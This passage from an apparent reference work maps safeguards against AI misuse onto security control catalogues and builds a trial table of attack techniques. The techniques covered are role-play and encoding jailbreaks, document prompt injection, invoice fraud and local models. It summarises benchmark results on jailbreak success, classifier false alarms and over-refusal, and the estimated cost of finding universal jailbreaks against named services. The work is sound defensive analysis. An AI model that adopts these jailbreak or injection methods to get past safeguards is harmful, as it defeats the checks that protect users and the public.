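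Classifiers are separate programs that look for signs of misuse. An input classifier checks the request before the model answers, and an output classifier checks the answer before the user sees it. If a disguised request gets past the input classifier, the output classifier may still detect a harmful answer. Anthropic also uses probes, which monitor the model's internal activity for similar signs.

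Account monitoring tracks what a user does over time. NIST suggests scanning with automated methods and having people check what the scan flags, which saves effort and exposes fewer private conversations to reviewers. If the developer finds misuse, it can ban the account. Developers can also use identity checks to limit sensitive uses to verified users, as Anthropic does in its programme for security professionals.

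Tool limits restrict what a model can do, for example by stopping an email assistant from sending anything without approval. In a staged release, a developer gives a new model to a small group before releasing it to the public. Anthropic does this through Project Glasswing, which Guru and colleagues describe as a way to study the hacking abilities of the company's most capable model before wider release.

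### Fitting the safeguards into NIST 800-53

The simplest choice of columns would be the controls in NIST 800-53, which CTID used. NIST wrote 800-53 to protect individuals, other organisations and the nation as well as the organisation that adopts it, so its purpose includes preventing harm to outsiders. Six of the eight safeguards below have at least a rough match in 800-53.

| Safeguard | Nearest control in NIST 800-53 | Would CTID's rules keep it? |
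|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | None | – |
| Input classifiers | SI-10, information input validation | Yes |
| Output classifiers | SI-15, information output filtering | Yes |
| Account monitoring | SI-4, system monitoring; AU-6, audit record review; AC-2(12), monitoring accounts for atypical use | No, although CTID's table includes SI-4 |
| Bans | AC-2, account management; AC-2(13), disabling the accounts of high-risk individuals | AC-2 only |
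| Identity checks | IA-12, identity proofing | Yes |
| Limits on tools | AC-6, least privilege | Yes |
| Staged release | None | – |

Among safeguards against AI misuse, limits on the tools an AI system can use fit existing security controls best. Least privilege means giving each user or program only the access it needs, and NIST has already said that this applies to AI agents.

The classifiers fit NIST's controls less well. SI-10 is about whether an input is valid, such as whether it has an acceptable length and character set. A request for help with a weapon can pass that check. SI-15 requires an organisation to check that a program's output matches the expected content, which is hard to specify for a chatbot that might write a poem or a tax summary. Open Security Architecture's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5 Control Catalogue* lists SI-15 in none of NIST's low, moderate and high baselines, which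 are ready-made selections of controls for systems of different importance. Many organisations therefore won't have it in place.

IA-12 establishes only who someone is, but a developer running a programme for security professionals also needs to know whether that person works in security.

Refusal training, training-data filtering and unlearning have no natural place in 800-53 because it mostly governs how people build, configure and monitor a system, and has no requirements for what a model may output. The nearest entry for refusal training is SA-15(1), under which a developer sets quality metrics for its software. A developer could choose refusal rate as a metric, but the control would then require it to measure refusals without specifying how to produce them.

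Staged release gives a product to some users before others. CM-4 requires an organisation to analyse the impact of a change before making it. This analysis is useful preparation for a release, but an organisation could satisfy CM-4 and still give the model to everyone on the same day.

Many of these matches are loose for a more general reason. In AI 800-1, NIST separates unauthorised access, in which an intruder breaks into a system, from unauthorised use, in which someone with legitimate access does something forbidden with it. Its example of unauthorised use is jailbreaking. NIST recommends 800-53 for assessing how easily an intruder could gain access to the model. A jailbreaker is usually a customer who has permission to send prompts, so a control that enforces permissions does not block the attempt.

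### What CTID's rules would remove

CTID's rules exclude the Audit and Accountability and Incident Response control families. Applying the same exclusion to AI misuse would leave out much of what developers depend on, including the kind of monitoring that exposed the GTG-1002 hacking campaign.

A table built on CTID's rules would keep AC-2, so it could list a ban as a way of preventing misuse. But it would leave out the log review (AU-6) from which the developer learns whom to ban, and the incident handling (IR-4) through which staff investigate and decide. It would also leave out AC-2(12) and AC-2(13), the two entries closest to what developers do, because they are enhancements.

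The rules would also remove much of AI 800-1. One of its seven objectives, to monitor and respond to misuse, contains five practices: monitoring, incident response, channels for reporting misuse, legal protection for outside researchers, and bounties for people who find flaws. Bounties might remain for the same reason as vulnerability scanning, because they can lead to a fix. The rules would remove monitoring and probably most of incident response.

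NIST staff used a wider scope when they began matching 800-53 controls to attacks on AI. Seven of the eleven controls they have worked out in detail so far are enhancements, and they propose adding event logging (AU-2) and log review (AU-6). A misuse table should use the same scope and label logging and log review as detection, a label CTID already uses in its product tables.

### NIST's control overlays

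That work is part of a project on overlays, which are selections of 800-53 controls with extra guidance for a particular kind of system. In January, NIST (2026) published an annotated outline of the first overlay, for AI that makes predictions. The method resembles CTID's. The team maps NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI to the controls in 800-53, notes which controls an organisation should already have under the moderate baseline, and adapts the controls to the use in question. Each finished entry lists the ID numbers of the attacks it addresses, so the overlay is itself a crosswalk between attacks and controls.

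Many of the entries are specific enough to check. For RA-5 (vulnerability scanning), NIST recommends scanning at deployment, after any significant change to the model or its data pipeline, and at intervals the organisation sets. An auditor can compare the scan records with this schedule.

The links are less reliable. SC-5(3) covers detecting denial-of-service attacks, but the only attack number listed for it is the one for model extraction, in which an attacker tries to copy a model by querying it. SI-4(2), automated monitoring, has the same single number, although NIST's explanation of it also mentions poisoning and evasion attacks. These may be slips in an early outline. CTID made the same kind of mistake in its first releases and spent several versions correcting it.

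The larger problem is that the overlay doesn't deal with jailbreaks. Its two example systems predict when machinery will need maintenance and which job applicants will succeed, and users can't prompt either one to explain how to make a weapon. NIST plans separate overlays for generative AI, AI developers and agents, which would be much more relevant.

NIST planned to issue the first overlay as a full draft by the end of June 2026, but in late October the project's web page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still offered only the January outline. Its latest news was a change of name, because an executive order of September 29 requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". NIST hopes to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources. Organisations may adopt as many or as few of the suggestions as they like.

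The outline uses the 2025 edition of NIST's attack taxonomy. On November 9, 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft of the next edition, open for comment until December 18. The draft concentrates on agents and has a new index of attacks on them. The overlays could therefore be out of date before the first one is final, whereas CTID's table took somewhat longer to become outdated.

Even a complete set might leave out most misuse, because its stated focus is the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and users. In the translated invoice reminder example, nobody steals, corrupts or blocks anything on the developer's side. NIST seems aware of the gap. Its *COSAiS Use Cases*, a page last updated in January 2026, says that a mapping from 800-53 to the practices in AI 800-1 could help developers, "resources pending". That mapping would be close to the table needed for this comparison,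 but the October page doesn't offer it.

### NIST's guidance on misuse

AI 800-1 is the only one of the six catalogues that is mainly about misuse. It covers "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security or public safety. Its examples of misuse include weapons development, hacking and sexual-abuse imagery.

The guidance is voluntary and has never become final. The US AI Safety Institute, then part of NIST, issued the second draft in January 2025, and NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* invited comments until March 15 of that year. The overlay project still called the guidance a draft in October 2026.

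The draft has 20 practices under its seven objectives, and an appendix with six groups of example mitigations. All the safeguards above appear there in some form, although the advice to restrict a model's high-risk features only implies limits on tools.

Some of the practices are much easier for an outsider to check than others. Anyone can see whether a developer has a bounty programme, but "Implement safeguards proportionate to the model's misuse risk" is much harder to audit, because reasonable people could disagree about what is proportionate. NIST partly makes up for this by listing records a developer could keep. For a red-team test of safeguards, these include the team's goal, expertise, resources, level of access and time. An auditor could at least use these records to judge whether the test was serious.

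NIST leaves it to developers to link threats to safeguards. In Practice 2.1, it asks them to match the dangerous capabilities they expect a model to have with suitable mitigations. The developer first writes threat profiles, each describing who might misuse the model, for what task, in what way, and how harm would follow. A criminal gang and a foreign government that both want to find software flaws would have separate profiles.

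NIST is recommending something like a crosswalk that each company would fill in for itself and perhaps keep private. CTID built its public table to avoid this duplication of work. The rows of NIST's version would be threat profiles, which describe what an attacker wants. A developer also needs the rows of a technique table, such as jailbreak primitives, which describe how the attacker gets past a refusal.

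### Catalogues from security organisations

The other four catalogues were written by people who mostly see an AI system as something to defend from outsiders. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) judged that neither ATLAS nor OWASP's Top 10 lists of AI risks cover harmful content, and that NIST's attack taxonomy covers it only partly. Cisco was promoting its own framework and gave it full marks on all seven dimensions it chose, which calls for some caution about the scores, but the general point about harmful content seems right. Cisco's framework lists threats, so it can't be used for the table's columns, but its 25 categories of harmful content could be used to record the subject of a request.

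MITRE's *ATLAS*, started in October 2020, has the great advantage that it already links mitigations to techniques. It had 32 mitigations in November 2025, according to Vectra AI, and may well have more now. It has reached at least version 2026.07.

The mitigations are less specific than NIST's controls. The first, AML.M0000, as shown in CIRCL's 2024 copy, *mitre atlas course of action*, advises organisations to limit what they publish about their machine learning systems, and to consider withholding researchers' names and the structure of departments. There is no clear point at which an organisation has done enough of this. The copy also tags the link between this mitigation and a technique as "almost-certain". The tag probably indicates confidence that the link belongs in the data, rather than confidence that the mitigation works.

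The ATLAS entries that are useful against misuse are very broad. One covers guardrails, which include input and output filters, and another covers model alignment, which includes refusal training. A third covers both verifying users' identities before they use a model in production and monitoring their queries for misuse. A crosswalk would need to list these two controls separately, because verified users can still misuse the model and monitoring can catch misuse even when users are unverified.

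These entries might be more useful for linking attack techniques to controls, as ATT&CK's mitigations were for CTID, if someone first split ATLAS's single jailbreak entry into narrower ones.

The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix looks most like NIST 800-53. Released in July 2025, it has 243 control objectives in 18 domains, 17 from the Alliance's Cloud Controls Matrix and one for model security. The objectives are written like requirements, so an auditor can use them, and the Alliance marks which kind of company is responsible for each. Open Security Architecture has mapped its 800-53 catalogue to version 1 of the matrix.

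The matrix links controls to threats only through broad categories such as data poisoning and model theft. A jailbreak would probably count as manipulating the model. The invoice fraud has no obvious category, because the fraudster uses the service in the ordinary way.

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, develops a risk map from material that Google donated in September 2025. Google's version had 15 risks, such as prompt injection and model theft. The map is machine-readable and links each risk to controls, the affected parts of the system and the people responsible. This structure works well for a crosswalk, but the controls are short and general, so a company could claim to have "input validation" with almost any filter.

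The AI Exchange, run by the security non-profit OWASP, is an open guide that volunteers edit continuously. It also lists controls under each threat, and it often explains where a control falls short, which CTID's NIST table never does. Continuous editing keeps the guide current but makes it hard to use in a crosswalk, which needs fixed entries. If a mapper links a technique to a paragraph today, the paragraph may mean something different next month.

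| Catalogue | Status | Size | Specific enough to check? | Links threats to safeguards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS mitigations | Published, with monthly releases | 32 in November 2025 | Seldom | Yes, to techniques |
| NIST overlays | Outline of one overlay, January 2026 | 11 controls worked out, 48 more proposed | Often | Yes, to NIST's attack taxonomy |
| NIST AI 800-1 | Second draft, January 2025 | 20 practices | Sometimes | No, each developer makes its own links |
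| AI Controls Matrix | Published July 2025 | 243 control objectives | Usually | Only to broad categories |
| CoSAI risk map | In development | 15 risks in Google's original | Seldom | Yes, to risks |
| OWASP AI Exchange | Continuously edited | Dozens of controls | Sometimes | Yes, to threats |

None of these catalogues could supply the columns as it stands. AI 800-1 covers the right subject, while 800-53 and the AI Controls Matrix have the right form. A team could start with the example mitigations in AI 800-1, split any that work at different points or that different people operate, and rewrite each as a requirement with blanks to fill in. For example, "Apply refusal training" could become a requirement to train the model to refuse requests on a stated list of subjects and to measure how often it refuses them before each release. The developer would choose the subjects and the acceptable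 rate, as organisations do with the blanks in 800-53, and outsiders could then check whether the developer had met that rate.

Some important safeguards would still be missing because no AI company operates them. NIST notes that controls on physical materials may matter more than anything done to the model, and recommends working with scientists to improve the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. An attacker could therefore still face obstacles even if the entry for biological weapons had a "no" in every column.

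### Who operates each safeguard

An organisation that adopts NIST 800-53 is responsible for all the controls it selects, even if a supplier implements some of them. Responsibility for an AI product is more divided. Suppose a software company sells a law firm an email assistant built on another company's model. The model's developer trains it to refuse harmful requests and to ignore instructions hidden in messages. The software company, as the deployer, decides whether the assistant must ask before sending anything. The law firm decides which mailboxes the assistant may read.

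The model's developer would therefore learn very little from a "yes" for limits on tools, since the deployer and the law firm set those limits. Each column needs to be labelled with who operates the safeguard. Otherwise all three companies could see in the table that a safeguard exists against a technique, and each could assume that one of the others operates it.

Monitoring is the hardest safeguard to divide between the developer and the deployer. The developer may see the deployer as one large account with thousands of people behind it. If one of them misuses the model, the developer can't ban that person without the deployer's help, and banning the deployer's account would cut off everyone else. The deployer can identify the person but doesn't see what they do through other products.

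Criminals can exploit this arrangement. Whitehouse (2026), in *CTO at NCSC Summary*, quotes a warning from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that attackers are combining agent software with cheap open models or "illegal API resellers", who resell access to someone else's model. When an attacker uses a reseller, the developer's identity check applies to the reseller or to the owner of a stolen account, and a ban makes the attacker look for another supplier.

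NIST gives duties to other companies too. Cloud providers can help protect the model's weights from theft, and the sites that host models for download can set terms of use and report misuse. However, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users among the matters that still need clarifying. Published in November 2026, it reports the findings of a May workshop on AI incidents, including misuse, that more than 400 people attended.

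When a developer releases a model's weights, most of its safeguards pass to whoever runs the copy.

| Safeguard | Usual operator of a hosted model | After the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Developer | Remains at first, but anyone with the weights can train it away |
| Input and output classifiers | Developer, sometimes also the deployer | Work only if the person running the model installs them |
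| Account monitoring | Developer and deployer | Impossible on a private computer |
| Bans | Developer and deployer | Can't take back a downloaded copy |
| Identity checks | Developer and deployer | Possible at the first download, but not when people pass copies on |
| Limits on tools | Deployer and user organisation | The person running the model sets them |
| Staged release | Developer | Over, and the developer can't reverse it |

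Honest businesses that download an open-weight model can restore most of these safeguards, and many do. Someone who wants to misuse the model has no reason to restore them, and monitoring and bans are then lost entirely.

The developer has the most influence before release. NIST suggests offering the model through a hosted service first, to see how people misuse it, and publishing the weights later. It also mentions training methods that make refusals harder to remove. Protection from filtering the training data should last longer than protection from refusal training, because an attacker has to teach the model the missing knowledge rather than just remove its refusals. But an attacker who already has that knowledge in a usable form has less need of the model.

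After the release, NIST's remaining suggestions are to collect reports of misuse and to ask hosting sites to deal with versions of the model modified to increase misuse. Asking hosting sites to act may make those versions harder to find, but it doesn't affect copies people already have.

A crosswalk therefore needs to record how the model is distributed as well as who operates each safeguard. The same model can be available both through its developer's service and as a download, and a "yes" for account monitoring would be true only for the service.

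## A trial table of AI attack techniques and safeguards

A small table is enough to try CTID's four-step method on AI misuse. The one below is this reference's own illustration, and nobody has adopted it or tested it as a whole. It has five safeguards and six rows:

- **Role-play:** a user asks for help with a weapon as part of a story.
- **Encoding:** the user disguises the same request in a code.
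- **Role-play and encoding:** a composite of the two.
- **Document injection:** text hidden in an email attachment tells an assistant to forward private files.
- **Invoice fraud:** a fraudster asks for a translation of a payment reminder, with no jailbreak.
- **Local model:** someone asks for help with the weapon from a model on their own computer.

Every row has a fixed subject, because a safeguard may recognise one kind of harm and miss another.

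### Filling in the cells

The first step is to read the mitigations. The table takes refusal training, account monitoring and the two classifiers from those in ATLAS. The classifiers have separate columns because they work at different points. Limits on tools come from NIST's principle of least privilege.

The second step is to study each technique, and the third is to identify which safeguards could stop it. Encoding, for example, works if the model can read the disguised request but the safeguard can't.

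The fourth step is to apply the scope rules. CTID's rules would remove account monitoring, but the trial table keeps it and labels it "Detects". As in the NIST table, "Prevents" means the safeguard may stop some attempts. An asterisk marks a cell on which two careful mappers could disagree.

| Technique | Refusal training | Input classifier | Output classifier | Account monitoring | Limits on tools |
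|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | Prevents | Prevents | Prevents | Detects* | No |
| Encoding | Prevents* | Prevents* | Prevents | Detects* | No |
| Role-play and encoding | Prevents* | Prevents* | Prevents | Detects* | No |
| Document injection | Prevents* | Prevents | No* | Detects* | Prevents |
| Invoice fraud | No | No | No | Detects* | No |
| Local model | Prevents* | No | No | No | No |

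The last two rows cover the invoice request and the local model. The invoice request looks innocent, so only the account's history could reveal the misuse. On a local model, refusal training still works until the owner removes it, but the other safeguards apply only if the owner wants them.

**Refusal training** gets a plain "Prevents" for role-play because a developer can include stories and characters in the training examples. Its effect on encoding is doubtful because the training may not have covered disguised requests, and the composite has the same problem. For document injection, the rating depends on the definition of refusal training. Forwarding a file isn't a harmful request in itself, but some developers also train models to ignore instructions found in documents.

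**Input classifiers.** The role-play request mentions the weapon openly, so classifiers can look for it directly. They have to decode the encoded versions first, and some can't. Classifiers can also look for instructions hidden in a document. But the Center for Internet Security's *New CIS Report Warns Prompt Injection Attacks Pose Growing Risk* (2026) lists emails, websites and other data as hiding places too, so classifiers have to check everything the assistant reads.

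**Output classifiers.** In the three jailbreak rows, the answer itself is harmful. An attacker can ask for an encoded answer, but not every attacker will. With document injection, the assistant might write an innocent summary while forwarding the files, so a mapper who counts the assistant's actions as output would change "No" to "Prevents".

**Account monitoring.** All five "Detects" entries are open to the objection that a developer who notices misuse can ban the account, which prevents the next attempt. Document injection is an awkward case because the account belongs to the victim.

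**Limits on tools.** An assistant that needs approval before forwarding anything can't carry out the hidden instruction on its own. In the jailbreak and invoice rows, the model only writes text, so there is no tool to limit.

Every row has at least one link, so coverage is 100%. But 12 of the 30 cells have an asterisk, and if a stricter mapper changed all the doubtful links to "No", only four of the six rows would still have a link and coverage would fall to 67%. The other two rows are the invoice fraud and the local model, neither of which needs a jailbreak.

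### Measurements in place of "Prevents"

Researchers have tested several of these combinations, or something close to them:

| Technique and safeguard | Result | Harmless requests wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play and similar templates, against refusal training | 35.7% of answers unsafe (Maple and colleagues) | Not measured |
| Encoding, against refusal training | Between 12.0% and 14.9% of answers unsafe (Maple and colleagues) | Not measured |
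| Text disguised as a picture made of characters, against classifiers | The median classifier caught 11.6% (Waibl and colleagues) | Most, for the two that caught it best |
| Composites of many kinds, against whole AI services | From none to 6.3% of random combinations worked reliably (Timm and colleagues) | Not measured |
| Prompt injection, against a specialised classifier | 92.1% caught (Waibl and colleagues) | 0.3% |

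There is no comparable figure for the invoice fraud or for a local model whose owner has removed its refusals.

#### Refusal training

The first two results come from the MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark. Maple and colleagues tested eight models with public weights. These models come without the classifiers a developer may run around its own service, so the results probably depend mostly on the models' training. The team sent each model 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of 11 kinds of harm, first as written and then with jailbreaks applied. The jailbreaks raised the share of unsafe answers from 11.08% to 18.65%.

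Encoding therefore did little better than asking directly, while role-play did about three times as well. The trial table suggests the opposite, because it marks encoding as the doubtful cell and gives role-play a plain "Prevents". A mapper working from descriptions could easily make this mistake.

However, the low figure for encoding may not be due to good safeguards. Maple and colleagues point out that a model can give a harmless answer because it fails to understand a disguised request. A more capable model might understand the request and comply, so the figure could rise when the developer improves the model.

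The effect of jailbreaks also depends on the subject of the request. Jailbreaks raised the rate of unsafe answers about violent crime from 1.56% to 16.67%, but the rate for sexual content fell from 20.31% to 17.67%. The starting rates aren't typical of everyday use, because the team picked requests that at least two of twelve models had answered unsafely in an earlier screening.

The automated judge is a bigger source of doubt. When the team compared it with human labels, it had passed 16.4% of the unsafe answers and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. The second figure can't hold for the whole benchmark. If it did, a model that never gave an unsafe answer would still score 37.9%, twice the reported average under attack. The judge presumably makes fewer mistakes on the full set, perhaps because that set contains more plain refusals, but the size of the difference is unknown, so the ranking of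 attack families is safer to use than the percentages.

#### Classifiers

Waibl and colleagues tested 33 systems that can serve as classifiers, including general-purpose models asked to judge whether a text is harmful. They applied jailbreak techniques to 620 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones. The harmless requests matter because without them a classifier could score well by blocking anything that looks like a jailbreak.

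Lakera Guard, a commercial product, had the highest detection rate for jailbreaks, 95.3%, but it also flagged 81.9% of harmless requests written in the same style. The median specialised detector flagged 50.4% of these harmless requests, compared with 14.2% for general-purpose models. Many of these products would often flag a novelist's request for a scene in character.

The same behaviour would also improve a model's score on the MLCommons benchmark. Three of the eight models tested gave fewer unsafe answers to jailbreaks than to plain requests, possibly because they had learned to refuse the style. Without a figure for how often the models refuse harmless requests, a reader can't tell a careful model from one that refuses every story.

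The best input classifier caught 94.9% of plain harmful requests and flagged none of the harmless ones. It took about a fifth of a second per request and cost about 13 cents per thousand. But Waibl and colleagues left out borderline requests, so these results don't cover the invoice.

Prompt injection is the one area where specialised detectors clearly outperformed general-purpose models. No general-purpose model caught more than 69.2%; PIGuard's figures are in the table above. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the researchers asked the general-purpose models to look for harm, not injected instructions. They also didn't test AI agents, so PIGuard might do worse on a single injected sentence buried in a long attachment.

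If a company's assistant reads a million harmless documents a day, a false alarm rate of 0.3% produces 3,000 false alarms a day. Lakera Guard caught 95.6% of injections, slightly more than PIGuard, but its 14.4% false alarm rate would produce 144,000 a day.

#### Whole services

For the AI Security Leaderboard, Timm and colleagues tested commercial services from the outside. They built 1,000 random combinations of their primitives, and an experienced tester designed 500 more. The harmful requests, 72 per subject, covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and computer attacks.

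To save money, they first tried each combination on eight requests per subject and dropped any that worked on fewer than half. They tested the rest on 24 more requests and then on all 72. A combination that worked on at least 75% of the 72 counted as a universal jailbreak for that subject.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 designed by an expert | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
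|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |

All four companies train their models to refuse, so all four could put "Prevents" in the composite row, even though an attacker would find their services very different.

The counts for Grok and Gemini are probably too low. In a sample of 600 answers, the automated judges missed 23.6% of the jailbreaks that people had judged successful and counted only 2.3% of the failures as successes.

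These results don't fit neatly into one column because an outsider usually can't tell which safeguard stopped an attack. The tests without jailbreaks provide some evidence. In those tests, Claude Fable 5's service rejected every harmful request before the model wrote anything, so the model's own refusal training was never tested. GPT-5.6 Sol's service rejected at most 2.8% of the chemical requests at that stage, but none succeeded, so something later in the system must have stopped the rest. A developer could fill in each cell separately by switching off its safeguards one at a time.

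Timm and colleagues don't report how often the services refuse harmless requests, so a service that refused every chemistry question would look perfect in their table.

### Why a cell needs an attacker's budget

A low success rate is reassuring only if the attacker can't keep trying. If each attempt has a chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

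Chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With a 2% chance per attempt, this gives:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 35 | 51% |
| 100 | 87% |

A cell that says "stops 98% of attempts" could therefore describe a safeguard that usually fails within an afternoon.

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same 2% chance of success, regardless of earlier results. In practice, some attempts have a higher chance and others a lower one. If the 2% is an average over many prompts, of which one in fifty always works and the others never do, repeating one randomly chosen prompt 100 times leaves the chance of success at 2%. If instead one prompt in ten works a fifth of the time and the rest never work, 100 repeats raise the chance to only about 10%.

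Repeating a harmful request achieved little in tests by Timm and colleagues, who sent each of 360 requests ten times without a jailbreak. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, about 66 requests should have succeeded at least once. The actual numbers were 15 for Grok 4.5, one each for Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol, and none for Claude Fable 5. Seven of Grok's 15 were on radiological and nuclear subjects, so the risk was concentrated in certain requests.

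Changing the prompt helps less than it seems to if the new version is nearly the same. Timm and colleagues correct for this by measuring how many primitives two jailbreaks share:

Overlap = primitives in both ÷ primitives in either

A jailbreak made of primitives A, B and C overlaps by 2/4, or 0.5, with one made of A, B and D. They then work out how many really different jailbreaks a group contains. For N jailbreaks of equal weight, with the same overlap r between every pair, their formula reduces to:

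Effective number = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × r)

The correction reduces the count of jailbreaks according to how much they overlap. Ten with nothing in common still count as ten, ten with an overlap of 0.5 count as 1.8, and ten identical ones count as one. This raises the estimated effort of an attack, because a model with one weakness that appears in ten forms is harder to break by chance than a model with ten separate weaknesses.

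The odds also depend on how the developer and the attacker respond. The developer may ban the account after ten attempts, which would leave the attacker with an 18% chance of success unless a new account is easy to get. An attacker who learns from each refusal can improve the odds, so safeguards that withstand a fixed set of attacks can fail against someone who adapts.

A budget in dollars is more informative than a number of attempts, but the cost of an attack depends on how the attacker spends the money. The leaderboard's estimates are for an attacker who screens each jailbreak on eight requests and confirms the promising ones on about a hundred. For chemical requests to Gemini 3.1 Pro, this costs $307, compared with about $3,300 without the screening. Both figures are for an attacker who already has the team's software, which most attackers don't have.

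The $14,200 figure is only a statistical lower limit for random search, because no test can show that a working jailbreak doesn't exist. If none of 1,000 random combinations works, up to 0.3% of all combinations could still work, at 95% confidence. With over 100 million possible combinations, that would mean about 300,000 working jailbreaks.

### Calculating the cells from rules

Testing is expensive, and some groups would rather fill in the cells from records an organisation already keeps. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026) turns ATLAS's links between techniques and mitigations into rules that a computer can run.

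An assessor first gives each control a score from 0 (absent) to 3 (strong), based on files such as a security policy or a list of software versions. People then decide which controls make up each ATLAS mitigation. Some controls are mandatory, so the weakest one sets the limit. Others are compensating, meaning that they can stand in for one another, so the strongest one counts:

Strength of a mitigation = the lower of (weakest mandatory control, strongest compensating control)

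If one of the two lists is empty, the strength comes from the other list alone. The assessors gave KServe, an open-source program for running AI models, 2 for access control, 1 for rate limiting and 0 for abuse detection. If access control is mandatory for a mitigation and the other two are compensating, the mitigation's strength is 1, the lower of 2 and 1.

People also divide the mitigations for each technique into core and optional ones. The program then rates how feasible the technique is:

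| Feasibility | Condition |
|---|---|
| 3 (highest) | At least one core mitigation has a strength of 0 |
| 2 | No core mitigation is at 0, but one is at 1 or an optional one is at 0 |
| 1 | Every core mitigation is at 2 or more, but one is at exactly 2 or an optional one is at 1 |
| 0 (lowest) | Every core mitigation is at 3 and every optional one is at 2 or more |

A technique would get a 2 if its only core mitigation were the one in the KServe example. Unlike CTID's yes, this rating gives some indication of how well an organisation has implemented its controls, and anyone can trace it back to the files.

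#### What the researchers tested

Huang and colleagues applied the rules to five open-source AI projects and 54 ATLAS techniques. They used only 15 of their 62 controls, the ones for which a public code repository could contain evidence. When they hypothetically raised eight controls to the maximum, the number of techniques at the lowest feasibility level for KServe rose from two to nine. The 19 techniques at the highest level stayed there because core mitigations were still missing.

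They also changed copies of two projects by adding an automatic inventory of software components and a scan for flaws in the code. In each project, the rating for one technique fell from 1 to 0. This shows that real changes to a project affect its ratings, though only slightly.

A separate program checked 302 logical statements about the rules and found no exceptions. The rules always give an answer between 0 and 3, apply the conditions in the right order and never rate an attack as more feasible because a control got stronger. These guarantees are useful for software, but they don't show that the ratings match how feasible the attacks really are, and the researchers didn't run any attacks to test this.

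#### What still depends on judgement

People choose the scoring guide, the controls behind each mitigation, and which controls are core or optional. Huang and colleagues call these governance choices. To test how much the division into core and optional matters, they made every control mandatory. All 54 techniques then got the highest feasibility in all five projects, both before and after the improvements, because a single missing control was enough to invalidate each mitigation. The table could therefore no longer distinguish between projects or show the effect of the improvements.

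Scoring the controls was also less consistent than the word "deterministic" suggests. Two assessors scored the 15 controls for two projects and agreed exactly on 18 of the 30 scores. Nearly all their disagreements were by one level, so Huang and colleagues conclude that they would have little effect on the results. But in seven of the 12 disagreements, one assessor gave a 0 and the other didn't. That difference matters most under these rules because a 0 can push a technique straight to the highest level. The researchers didn't ask a second person to choose the controls behind each mitigation, which is the step closest to CTID's work.

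The method would be of little use for the jailbreak rows of the trial table. ATLAS has one entry for all of them, so the program would give role-play and encoding the same rating. A repository can show that a classifier exists, but not whether it can detect a disguised request.

The framework's more useful idea is to store human decisions in one numbered file, which holds the mapping, the scoring guide and the ATLAS version, with a log of reasons for changes. When something changes, the program recalculates every rating. CTID's table would have been much easier to update in this form.

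### What a cell should record

A usable cell would keep the short label for quick lookup and add a record of the test behind it. The two examples below use published results.

| Field | Document injection, input classifier | Composite, whole service |
|---|---|---|
| System and version | PIGuard, tested by itself | Grok 4.5, at its highest reasoning setting |
| Attack set | Two public collections of prompt injections | 1,000 random combinations, tried on harmful requests in five subjects |
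| Success rate | 7.9% got past the detector | 6.3% were universal jailbreaks in at least one subject |
| False-refusal rate | 0.3% of harmless prompts flagged | Not measured |
| Attacker effort | One fixed prompt per attempt | About $58 to find one, with the team's software |
| Date | 2026 | Week of July 13, 2026 |
| Operator | The company that deploys the assistant | The model's developer |
| Source | Waibl and colleagues | Timm and colleagues |

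The two success rates aren't comparable. An injection that gets past PIGuard may still fail because the assistant ignores it or lacks permission to forward files. The Grok figure counts only jailbreaks that worked on most requests about a subject. The entry for success should therefore state what counted as success and who or what judged it.

Empty fields are also informative. If false refusals are marked "Not measured", a buyer can see that the service might achieve its score by turning away honest users. Nearly the whole record for the invoice fraud would be empty, which is more accurate than entering "Detects" in the hope that someone will notice a pattern.

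### The cost of measuring again

These records go out of date much faster than CTID's links. Timm and colleagues tested four models in the week of June 29, 2026, and two weeks later they tested newer models from three of the four developers. An update can also change the result for one subject and not another. Ten of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks on biological subjects for Grok 4.3 and none were for Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 did no better on the other four subjects.

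Classifiers also change between versions. When Waibl and colleagues used both GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 to detect jailbreaks, GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged 12.5% of harmless requests, down from 15.9% for GPT-5.2, but it caught 86.4% of attacks, down from 90.5%. A company that upgraded without retesting would have had weaker protection than its table showed.

Each new round of testing takes a lot of work. The first stage of the leaderboard's test, with 1,500 combinations, 40 requests and four models, takes 240,000 trials. Testing every combination on every request would take more than two million. People also had to label answers to check the automated judges, 600 for the leaderboard and 859 for the MLCommons benchmark. Systems can also become unavailable. Maple and colleagues lost two of their ten chosen models when the hosting company changed what it offered.

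Software can do much of the routine work. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense wrote its prompt injection scenarios as scripts that let the user choose the model, so a team can repeat the same attack after an upgrade. Wilson (2025), in *Automating Generative AI Guidelines*, a paper for the security training organisation SANS, applies the same idea to guidelines, an ATLAS mitigation that uses standing instructions to steer a model's behaviour. Wilson found that automated tests can measure how well these guidelines work against prompt injection during development. A developer that tests at this stage could update the table cell for every release with little extra work.

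A team would need to repeat some attacks in every test, so that it can compare versions, and add some new ones each time, in case the developer has blocked only the attacks already in the set.

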